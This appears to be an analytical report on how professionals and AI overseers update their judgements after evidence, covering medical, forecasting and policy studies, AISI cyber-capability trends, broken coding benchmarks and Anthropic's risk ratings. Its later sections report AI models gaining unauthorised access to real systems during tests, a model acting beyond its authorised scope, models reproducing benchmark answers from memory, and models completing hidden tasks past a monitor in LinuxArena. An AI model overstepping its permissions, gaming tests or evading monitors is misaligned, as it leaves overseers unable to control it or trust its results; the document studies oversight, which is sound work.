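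Auditors of company accounts show a similar effect. Like overseers, they have to combine favourable and unfavourable evidence into an opinion that others will rely on. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports that auditors gave more weight to later evidence when the evidence was mixed, but that order made no difference when all the evidence pointed the same way, as the belief-adjustment model predicts.

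All of these beliefs were about a treatment or a set of accounts. Ernst and colleagues also cite 1960s experiments by Chapman and Chapman that are closer to the reviewer's doubts about a test. Clinical psychologists who initially believed that a psychological test worked were fairly resistant to later evidence that it didn't. So a professional may overreact to a test's latest result while hardly changing her opinion of the test itself.

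### Doctors and the tests they order

Although radiologists gave too little weight to an unfamiliar AI, doctors can give too much weight to familiar tests. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan and colleagues asked 553 American practitioners, mostly physicians, to estimate the chance of disease in four imaginary patients before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers compared the answers with published evidence on how common each disease was and how accurate each test was.

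For heart disease, the typical practitioner responded to a positive exercise stress test as if its likelihood ratio were 21, when it was between 2 and 2.7 based on the evidence. For pneumonia, the typical practitioner responded to a positive chest X-ray as if the ratio were 4.8, when the true value was about 2.6. The response to a negative X-ray was about right.

Yet after that negative X-ray, the typical practitioner still put the chance of pneumonia at 50%, when it should have been between 10% and 19%. The error came from their estimate before the X-ray, which was about 80% when the evidence supported 25% to 42%. Someone who saw only the final estimate would conclude that doctors ignore negative tests.

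An overseer's colleagues could misjudge her in the same way. If she still trusts a model after a failed test, she may have updated correctly from an opinion that was too favourable to begin with. In that case, better information about the test would not help her much.

The practitioners didn't receive the tests' error rates, so they had to rely on their own beliefs about how accurate the tests were. They may have overreacted to the stress test more because they misjudged its accuracy than because they reasoned badly. Overseers may likewise overrate a benchmark because it is well known and widely used in the field.

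### Officials reading research

Policymakers resemble regulators most closely, because they read evidence that others produced and decide what to do about it. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) recruited 180 participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, including policymakers, practitioners such as staff of international organisations, and researchers. The participants saw results from evaluations of development programmes and revised their beliefs about how well the programmes worked.

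Policymakers started out more optimistic about the programmes than the other two groups and more certain they were right, although they said they were less familiar with the programmes. A high and confident prior therefore does not always reflect knowledge.

Vivalt and Coville found that participants revised their beliefs more after good news, meaning a result better than they had expected, than after bad news. Liang found the reverse with sources of uncertain accuracy, where people gave good news less weight. Officials may want development programmes to work, while a participant in an experiment with urns cares about a colour only because of the prize. If that is the reason for the difference, a reviewer at the company releasing a model may give a pass too much weight, and a regulator who has publicly warned about the same model may give it too little.

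Participants were also fairly insensitive to confidence intervals. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt describes this as not taking enough account of an estimate's uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 10 percentage points, give or take about 8, and a study then finds a rise of only 2 points. She should revise her estimate to about 2.5 points if the study's margin of error is 2 points, but only to about 8.4 if the margin is 16. Someone who ignores the margin might settle on 6 in both cases, underreacting to the precise study and overreacting to the imprecise one.

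The same neglect could matter a great deal for AI. An overseer who remembers the 71-hour figure from one of METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol but forgets how wide the interval was has lost most of the information in the result.

*The Biases of Policymakers* reports survey experiments with staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, adapted from classic experiments on bias. It concludes that the staff, who have professional experience with evidence, were consistently biased in ways similar to average people, and that their prior beliefs contributed to the bias.

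### Forecasters who take small steps

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a four-year tournament in which people made more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their predictions often and by small amounts. Less accurate ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

The second group sounds more like the participants who judged faces, who left most of their answers unchanged and made large changes to the rest. But small steps are a sign of skill in forecasting partly because most daily news about something like an election is weak evidence. Good forecasters also start with better estimates, so they have less to correct. A failure on the reviewer's sharp test is strong evidence, so dropping only from 90% to 85% would be a mistake, however often she revised.

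The tournament also measured people over years, on questions they chose to follow. Some of them revised their beliefs well, but that can't show that an overseer with one report and a deadline would do the same.

### How close are these jobs to AI oversight?

The table compares the jobs as people normally do them. The experiments often removed some of these features.

| Job | Feedback | Are error rates known? | Stakes | Accountability | Who decides? |
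|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist or other doctor | Partial | Often published | A patient's health | Colleagues, courts | Often one person |
| Academic | Slow, through replications | Partly, from statistics | Reputation, later research | Peers | Often one person |
| Auditor | Rare, unless accounts prove wrong | Seldom | Investors' money | Internal review, courts | A team |
| Policymaker | Slow | Partly, from statistics | Public money and welfare | Superiors, voters | Usually a group |
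| Tournament forecaster | Every question gets an answer | Learned from own scores | Low | Published scores | One person or a team |
| AI overseer | Mostly from incidents | Seldom | Possibly very high | Varies widely | Often a group |

Feedback is probably the most important difference between forecasters and overseers. A forecaster eventually finds out whether the event happened, but radiologists often don't find out whether their diagnosis was right. What they do learn depends on their own decisions, because a patient they declare healthy may never have another test. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Overseers have it in reverse, because a reviewer who approves a model may find out from its later behaviour that she was wrong, but if she blocks it, she may never learn whether it was safe. She could therefore go on being too cautious for years without noticing.

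Known error rates helped the professionals less than one might hope. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance and still gave its predictions little weight. However, Agarwal and colleagues had no comparison group of radiologists who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so we can't tell how much the information helped. Overseers rarely have comparable error rates for a safety test, because nobody has a large collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe on which to measure them.

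There is little evidence on how stakes affect belief revision. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the offer made no significant difference to the effect of the AI. They also found that the radiologists in the study were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients at work, which makes it less likely that they were careless because the cases were old. But a bonus creates much less pressure than the risk of releasing a model that helps someone build a weapon.

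Accountability might also change which errors people try to avoid. A radiologist could be reluctant to rule out cancer, because a missed case can lead to a lawsuit. Agarwal and colleagues considered this explanation for their results and rejected it, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. However, no patient in the experiment could sue them. A reviewer who will have to defend an approval in public may discount a passing test result in a way that these radiologists had no reason to.

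The experiments on radiologists and academics also recorded individual judgments. In a group, one person's doubts about a test can correct another's mistake. But if all the members have read the same report, they may treat their agreement as further evidence and repeat the radiologists' double counting on a larger scale.

### Which lay patterns recur among professionals?

Radiologists gave an AI's advice less weight than their own opinion, and academics and auditors gave too much weight to the latest of several conflicting results. Vivalt and Coville's participants judged the precision of a study about as poorly as lay people judged the strength of a signal. The doctors' overreaction to the stress test is harder to reconcile with the lay results. The test's likelihood ratio of 2 to 2.7 corresponds to being right about 67% to 73% of the time, and lay participants usually underreact to a source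 they know is this accurate.

Of the patterns seen in lay participants, the effect of labelling advice as human or AI seems the most likely to be weaker in professionals. It nearly disappeared among the dermatologists in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, though there were few of them.

It is not known whether other laboratory findings hold for professionals. The published results on radiologists don't show whether they usually leave an estimate unchanged, as lay participants did, or adjust most estimates slightly. None of these studies compared how professionals respond to a test when they know its accuracy with how they respond when they know only a range for it. Nor did any of them vary whether the source of a result stood to gain from it, which an overseer has to consider whenever they read a developer's report.

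The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the professionals were judging an AI model. The radiologists stated beliefs about patients, the academics about a treatment and the officials about development programmes. An experiment closer to oversight would ask safety reviewers how much they trusted an AI model before and after seeing a test result, and vary what they knew about the test.

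## How have overseers of frontier models revised their judgements after test results?

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence is the public record of 2025 and 2026. In a few cases, forecasters gave a probability both before and after learning a result. More often, an institution announced a new judgement about a model or a test, and outsiders have to infer the earlier one.

### A trial that surprised forecasters

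In mid-2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and very little instruction. One group had only the internet, while the other also had several LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

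*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 people expected beforehand: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
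| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about the same size, those results mean that roughly five people succeeded in one and four in the other. So few successes can't rule out a modest benefit from LLMs, but they are strong evidence against the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes.

Before the trial, the forecasters had also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates were not about any particular model.

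A fall of a third could easily be right, even after such a surprise, because the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. If a forecaster had attributed two-thirds of her 0.3% estimate to leaks and trained attackers, she should not have gone below 0.2%, even with proof that LLMs never help novices. Parry and colleagues note that the forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to reconstruct a virus by notably more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

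The result itself may not have moved everyone who changed their estimate. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately had less to learn from it, yet six of them (40%) lowered their risk estimate, the same share as in the whole group. The forecasters also saw one another's predictions, and their estimates moved closer together. Everyone who answered the second survey had learned the result, so the effect of the trial can't be separated from the effect of other people's opinions.

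### What people say they would do

The forecasters also estimated outbreak risk under hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If the success rate was 5% with the internet alone and 25% with LLMs, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the LLM group succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These answers seem inconsistent with the first survey. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed in the real trial, close to the hypothetical 25%, but put the outbreak risk at 0.3% rather than 0.7%. The forecasters could still have been consistent, since the two medians may belong to different people, and a rise from 5% in 2025 to 25% in 2026 would suggest fast progress in a way that 25% in a first trial would not. But people may also give a result more weight when they are asked to imagine it than when it is one of many things they already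 believe. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study moved only about half as far as they had said they would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test.

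Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. By their own forecasts, the experts should then have raised their estimates fivefold. Whether they did is unknown, because the institute released the o3 result together with the forecasts.

The second panel, which predicted the laboratory trial, made its first forecasts after August 2025, when the o3 result was already public, and its median was still 0.3%. This is only a hint of how forecasters responded to that result, because the two panels had different members, the second panel's definition of an outbreak also counted economic damage, and some of its members may never have heard of the o3 result.

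Others may have heard of the result and thought less of the test. When a model passes a test at least five years earlier than predicted, either AI is better or the test is easier than people thought, and both explanations deserve some weight. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, points out that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills miss much of the real world's complexity, so it is unclear what very high scores imply about biological risk. In the laboratory trial, LLMs from the summer of 2025 gave novices no measurable help, which supports this doubt.

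Surveys like these at least record in advance how much a result ought to count. METR (2025) used the same approach in a pilot on AI's ability to do AI research. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what various hypothetical test results would imply. METR ran the pilot because people disagreed so much about how to interpret existing measurements.

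### Forecasts about the whole field

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart. Despite the title, the question they answered twice was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, not when it will reach any milestone. They answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

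Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. Even a change within that range could still be large, since one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Another 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, so large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other in the average.

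The two surveys measured beliefs about the field rather than trust in a particular model. Over the same nine months, someone could reasonably conclude both that AI will matter more than she had thought and that the latest model is less safe than the one before. The shift also can't be attributed to any one test, because no single result separates the two surveys.

Survey participants predicted the longest time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The survey closed three days later, too soon to show much about how the panel reacted.

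### A trend that kept getting faster

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has revised its published estimate of how fast their cyber abilities are improving. It estimates the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

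Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI gave no third estimate and said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI had good reason to doubt how well its test measured the most capable models. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. A model that can handle 15-hour tasks and one that can handle 100-hour tasks would both get almost everything right, so a near-perfect score barely distinguishes between them. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate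 a figure.

The limit on text understates the models' ability, and none of this was a reason to think they were weaker than they looked. In a separate exercise, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on a small company network. AISI was sure that ability was growing quickly, and its only doubt was about the exact rate.

Nearly halving the estimate within three months was not necessarily an overreaction to a few strong models, nor was declining to change it in May necessarily an underreaction to two more. A growth rate fitted to a handful of models can change a lot when a new one arrives. The February estimate was also fairly robust, since leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar rate.

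Anthropic has since addressed a related question using an index of general ability that combines many benchmark scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, recent models are above the old trend line by about the same margin as Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that moved the whole line up, after which progress continued at its earlier rate. That would support AISI's decision to wait, but the evidence is thin. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 (95% interval 158 to 169) and Mythos 5 scored 159 (156 to 165), so the intervals overlap, and neither score measures cyberattack ability specifically.

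### Two withdrawn benchmarks

OpenAI came to doubt the tests it used to measure coding ability. In August 2024, it had published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems based on real bugs in public software projects. It had asked engineers to check the problems for faults. A model writes a fix for each bug, and automated tests check whether it works. The scores became a standard measure of coding ability, and OpenAI used them to help track dangerous capabilities.

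The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. Its engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of them had serious faults, such as tests that required a function name not given in the instructions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The best model was failing 19%, so faulty problems could account for most of its remaining failures.

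OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. An overseer who audits only bad results will tend to think better of the model each time. OpenAI partly corrected for this by checking for contamination, and found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible.

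In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, which it thought imperfect but less contaminated. By July, it had withdrawn that recommendation. The best score on Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This time an automated filter covered all 731 public tasks, and the reviewers also looked for tests lax enough to pass an incomplete fix.

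If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model failed only about 20%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what a badly written test required, passed because a test was too lax, or memorised the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

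OpenAI changed its mind about the tests, but it gave no revised estimate of how well any model writes code. Someone whose opinion of a model rose because of these scores should ignore future scores and also reconsider that opinion. Whether to raise or lower it isn't obvious, because strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination and lax tests make it look better.

Recent Claude models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Its judgement that the model can't replace its researchers now rests mainly on its staff's experience of using it. Staff had reported that Mythos Preview made them around four times as productive, but METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, suspects that those estimates were too high.

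### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It called the risk of harmful autonomous action "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, and the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, based its rating largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, on the grounds that Fable 5 had posed very low risk and Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies.

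Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in another test, which deliberately gave it internet access. In its risk report that month, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

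In its August report, Anthropic raised the rating, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one for the models the report covered. This is better evidence of lost trust than a comparison of the system cards for Opus 5 and for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September with a rating of "low", because those cards are about different models.

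The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence, but the incidents were new evidence, and uncertainty alone can raise a probability. For example, an overseer's tests might indicate a risk of 1 in 1,000. If an incident then makes her think there is a 10% chance that the tests missed something and the risk is really 1 in 100, her overall estimate nearly doubles, to 1.9 in 1,000, although her original argument still gives 1 in 1,000. A very small risk estimate has much more room to rise than to fall, so new doubt about a reassuring test will usually raise it.

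This case raised doubts about both the model and the test. If the outside company's environment had been properly sealed, Anthropic would have learned less about what its models do when they can reach real systems.

The earlier ratings also depended on which evidence Anthropic had found. Anthropic identified the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts. When Anthropic scanned those later, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. This incident therefore happened before Anthropic published its "very low but not negligible" rating for that model.

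By contrast, a worse test result for Mythos 5.1 did not change the rating. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided that this did not significantly weaken its case, partly because it had since moved to a stronger monitor. With visible reasoning on, Mythos 5.1 got past the new monitor 13.9% of the time, slightly less often than Mythos Preview had got past the old one (15%). With reasoning off, it succeeded 22% of the time, so in that setting the stronger monitor did not fully offset the model's greater capability. Another test of the same skill showed no increase over Mythos Preview. Whether Anthropic gave the 22% enough weight depends on how well LinuxArena predicts behaviour in real use, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

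### Can anyone read a bias into these decisions?

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The results clearly cast doubt on the model. But the plan may always have depended on the tests going well, so shelving the release does not show that OpenAI's trust had collapsed or that it had been too trusting when it made the plan.

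A decision is also weak evidence of how far a belief moved. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it is at least 95% sure the model is safe. It would shelve the model whether its confidence fell from 96% to 94% or to 40%. It would still release the model if its confidence fell from 99.9% to 96%, even though its estimate of the risk would have risen 40-fold. The 95% threshold depends on factors such as lawsuits, lost sales and the chance that a competitor releases first, which can change while the belief stays the same.

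In its August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating and said it had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It wasn't slowing development broadly. The fact that both announcements came in the same report doesn't establish that the higher rating kept Model 2 from release.

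We can't judge whether any of these revisions was too large or too small without the overseer's prior and a likelihood ratio. The forecasting surveys supply the prior, but the institutions mostly published a label or a growth rate, and a label like "very low" could cover a wide range of probabilities. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a dangerous model and a safe one would each break out of a badly configured test, which nobody knows. The change in Anthropic's rating could therefore be an overreaction to a few vivid incidents, a correct response to them, or a response that was too small and came too late.

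Public cases also probably make overseers look more responsive than they are, because an institution that reads a result and changes nothing may never mention it. The LinuxArena result is visible only because Anthropic explained at length why it had not changed its rating. Companies write these explanations for regulators, customers and critics, so the published reasons may not be the ones that mattered most internally.

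## What helps an overseer give a result its proper weight?

There is plenty of advice on weighing evidence, but the experiments behind it did not involve people who judge AI models for a living. Researchers have tested warnings, simpler displays and feedback on students and online participants, and in one case on loan specialists. Statistics and software safety offer more formal procedures, but these are supported only by argument.

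### Warnings

Stating an AI's overall accuracy hardly changed how people updated in the faces experiment by Kovach and colleagues. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested another easy remedy, telling people to stay sceptical, on 131 people. In two of its four experiments, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures were real or AI-made.

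Participants classified 216 images alone, then classified them again in a second session with advice that the researchers had scripted but presented as an AI's. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45%, and returned to 90%. All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that some errors would be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the others. This group was told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

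The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. The paper's abstract says the instruction worsened performance, but the difference between the groups is well within the margin of error, and the discussion section reports no change, with a small tendency to worsen. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit.

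The clearer effect was that the sceptical group gained less from the AI's advice when it was right (1.4 against 1.5, a small but credible difference). When the advice was wrong, it harmed them almost as much as it harmed the others (0.64 against 0.68). This makes sense because an instruction to be sceptical contains no information about which advice is wrong. A reviewer who follows it will give every test result less weight, whatever its likelihood ratio. People in the earlier experiments mostly gave an AI's advice too little weight already.

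Participants also rated their trust in the AI itself five times during the session. The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after the advice got worse, but its results, discussion and conclusion all report that it fell. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement from the psychologists' own research centre, quotes Peters as saying that participants trusted the AI "less and less". A fall is therefore more likely, although the signs in the published regression table would imply a rise if read with the comparison weights that the paper lists. Either way, the change was less than one point on a seven-point scale.

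Peters and Scharlau saw no clear change in trust after the AI's accuracy dropped to 75%, only after it dropped further. Trust did not recover when the advice improved, but performance with the AI returned to its earlier level, apparently because people had gone back to using the advice.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first experiment, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease with an AI's help by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The AI was wrong about 10 of 60 samples, always the ones with 40% dark cells. The students then continued without it.

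| What students read about the AI | Errors on those samples with the AI | Errors on such samples afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The warning did no visible harm, since the groups did equally well on samples where the AI was right. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two messages was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The uninformed students gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when it was 17%), but they still followed its bad advice most often. In a later experiment, a general warning gave some protection,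 but students with the AI still made more errors than students without it.

The two studies' results probably differ because the students could check the AI's answer by looking carefully at the cells, while many of the Paderborn participants found their task hard. A warning may therefore help a reviewer who can read a test's transcripts and look for scoring mistakes, but a reviewer who sees only the word "pass" has nothing to check.

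### Simpler results

Overseers might also do better with less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny loans based on real applications. Each specialist decided ten cases under each of five conditions: without an AI, with an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, or knowing only whether that estimate was above 30%, above 50% or above 70%. The specialists earned a bonus for each correct decision, and a wrong approval cost them the same as a wrong denial.

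| Information from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Exact estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Less information can sometimes help. Suppose a specialist should approve any loan for which the AI's estimate is above 50%, but she distrusts the AI and approves only those above 65%. She wrongly rejects the loans between 50% and 65%. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell those loans from the ones at 90%, and the message as a whole is favourable enough that she approves them all. This works only if the cutoff is where the right decision changes, which is why the messages about 30% and 70% didn't help.

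This is the best evidence for any of these remedies because the participants were professionals and the researchers had predicted the result. But Dreyfuss and Hoong measured the quality of decisions, not trust in the AI. Even with the best message, the specialists did worse than the AI would have done alone (82%), and in this task they had no useful information that the AI lacked.

An overseer often has other information, which is harder to combine with a test result reported as yes or no, since a 51% chance that the model is safe and a 99% chance can produce the same message. The cutoff also has to suit her decision. If she needs to be 95% sure that a model is safe before she approves its release, "more likely safe than not" is the wrong message, and a pass mark that a developer chose for its own purposes may be no better. A regulator and a customer who need different levels of certainty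 would need different cutoffs.

### Learning how the cases turned out

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues tested whether people use an AI better if they learn the right answers (*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, 2021; published at a conference in 2024). They ran two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people, using a prediction model from before chatbots were common. Participants estimated the chance that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer. Some also learned what each couple had decided before moving on to the next.

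The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. Feedback increased reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy by less, and reliably only in the first experiment. Explanations of how the AI had reached its prediction had no dependable effect on reliance or accuracy. Participants whose estimates had just become less accurate because they followed the AI gave it less weight in the next couple of cases, even though it was more accurate than they were on average. Feedback from one case at a time can therefore lead people to give a single bad outcome too much weight.

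*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with an AI. Only 10 of them told participants the right answers. With this feedback, the human and AI together tended to do slightly better than whichever was better alone, and without it they tended to do slightly worse. The difference between studies with and without feedback was 0.34 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69).

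The gap between studies with and without feedback was larger, at 0.60, when the AI explained itself. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only when people can learn whether to believe them. This is tentative, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies may account for the gap. Ahn and colleagues did vary feedback, and they found no sign that feedback and explanations work better together.

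Experience also has limits. *The confidence equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit with an AI's help over three sessions. Their accuracy improved and their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, but they rarely stopped anchoring on their own first impression.

Overseers get little feedback of this kind, but an organisation could create some. It could give reviewers old test reports with the models' names removed, ask how likely each model was to avoid a serious incident, and then reveal what happened. After enough cases, a reviewer would know whether nine in ten of the models she rated at 90% did avoid one. This is only a suggestion, and it would work best for common failures, because a reviewer could go through hundreds of old reports without finding a catastrophe.

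### Writing the probabilities down first

A reviewer can also decide what each result would mean before she sees it. Suppose a test gives a model several hundred dangerous requests and counts how often it complies. Beforehand, the reviewer writes down how probable each result would be from a safe model and from an unsafe one. Together with her prior of 90%, these probabilities determine her updated probability for each result.

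| Times the model complies | If safe | If unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Her trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 97% |
| Once or twice | 15% | 25% | 0.6 | 84% |
| More often | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 47% |

If she needs 95% confidence to approve the release, only a perfect result is enough. One or two failures should make her less confident, even though she might have called them a near-pass. The probabilities in each column must add up to 100%, so if one result is more likely from a safe model, another must be more likely from an unsafe one. This means she can't count every possible result as evidence of safety.

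Her 25% is a guess, but she can work out how wrong it could be before her decision changes. To get from 90% to 95%, she needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2.1, so a perfect result justifies approval only if fewer than 38% of unsafe models would achieve one. A group can discuss whether the share is below 38% more easily than how much to trust the test.

Suppose a colleague with the same prior thinks that unsafe models often recognise tests, and gives an unsafe model a 60%, 20% and 20% chance of producing the three results. His trust would end at 92%, 87% or 69%, so he wouldn't approve whatever the result. The two of them therefore know before running the test that it can't settle their disagreement. They would do better to look for a test that is harder for models to recognise.

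The table can also guard against double counting. If the model has already passed a similar test at the developer, the reviewer should ask how often an unsafe model *that passed the first test* would get a perfect result on this one. If her answer is 70% instead of 25%, and her figure for a safe model stays at 80%, a perfect result raises her trust only to 91%. She should also decide in advance what counts as complying, so that she can't later classify unclear answers to fit what she already believes. Another row for "something else" would cover surprises, such as an attack on the test system.

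This procedure follows directly from Bayes' rule, but that doesn't show that overseers who use it judge better. An overseer may also change her view less than she predicted, as people did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. A written table would let her see that gap, but not whether her prediction or her later reaction was closer to the truth. The table could also make guesses look like measurements.

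### Assuming the worst about the prior

The procedure still relies on the reviewer's prior. Stating a prior is harder for engineers who assess safety-critical software, because theirs should give a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly state that much. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only part of the prior and assume the worst about the rest. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method and notes that researchers have since applied it to autonomous vehicles.

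In the simplest case, an assessor has a doubt *x* that a system's failure rate is at most *y*. She says nothing else. The worst prior that fits her statement puts all of her confidence on a rate of exactly *y* and all of her doubt on a system that always fails:

highest chance of failure next time = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose an overseer is 95% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If she is wrong, the system could fail every time, so she can claim only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. That is about 50 times the 1-in-1,000 rate, and nearly all of it comes from her 5% doubt.

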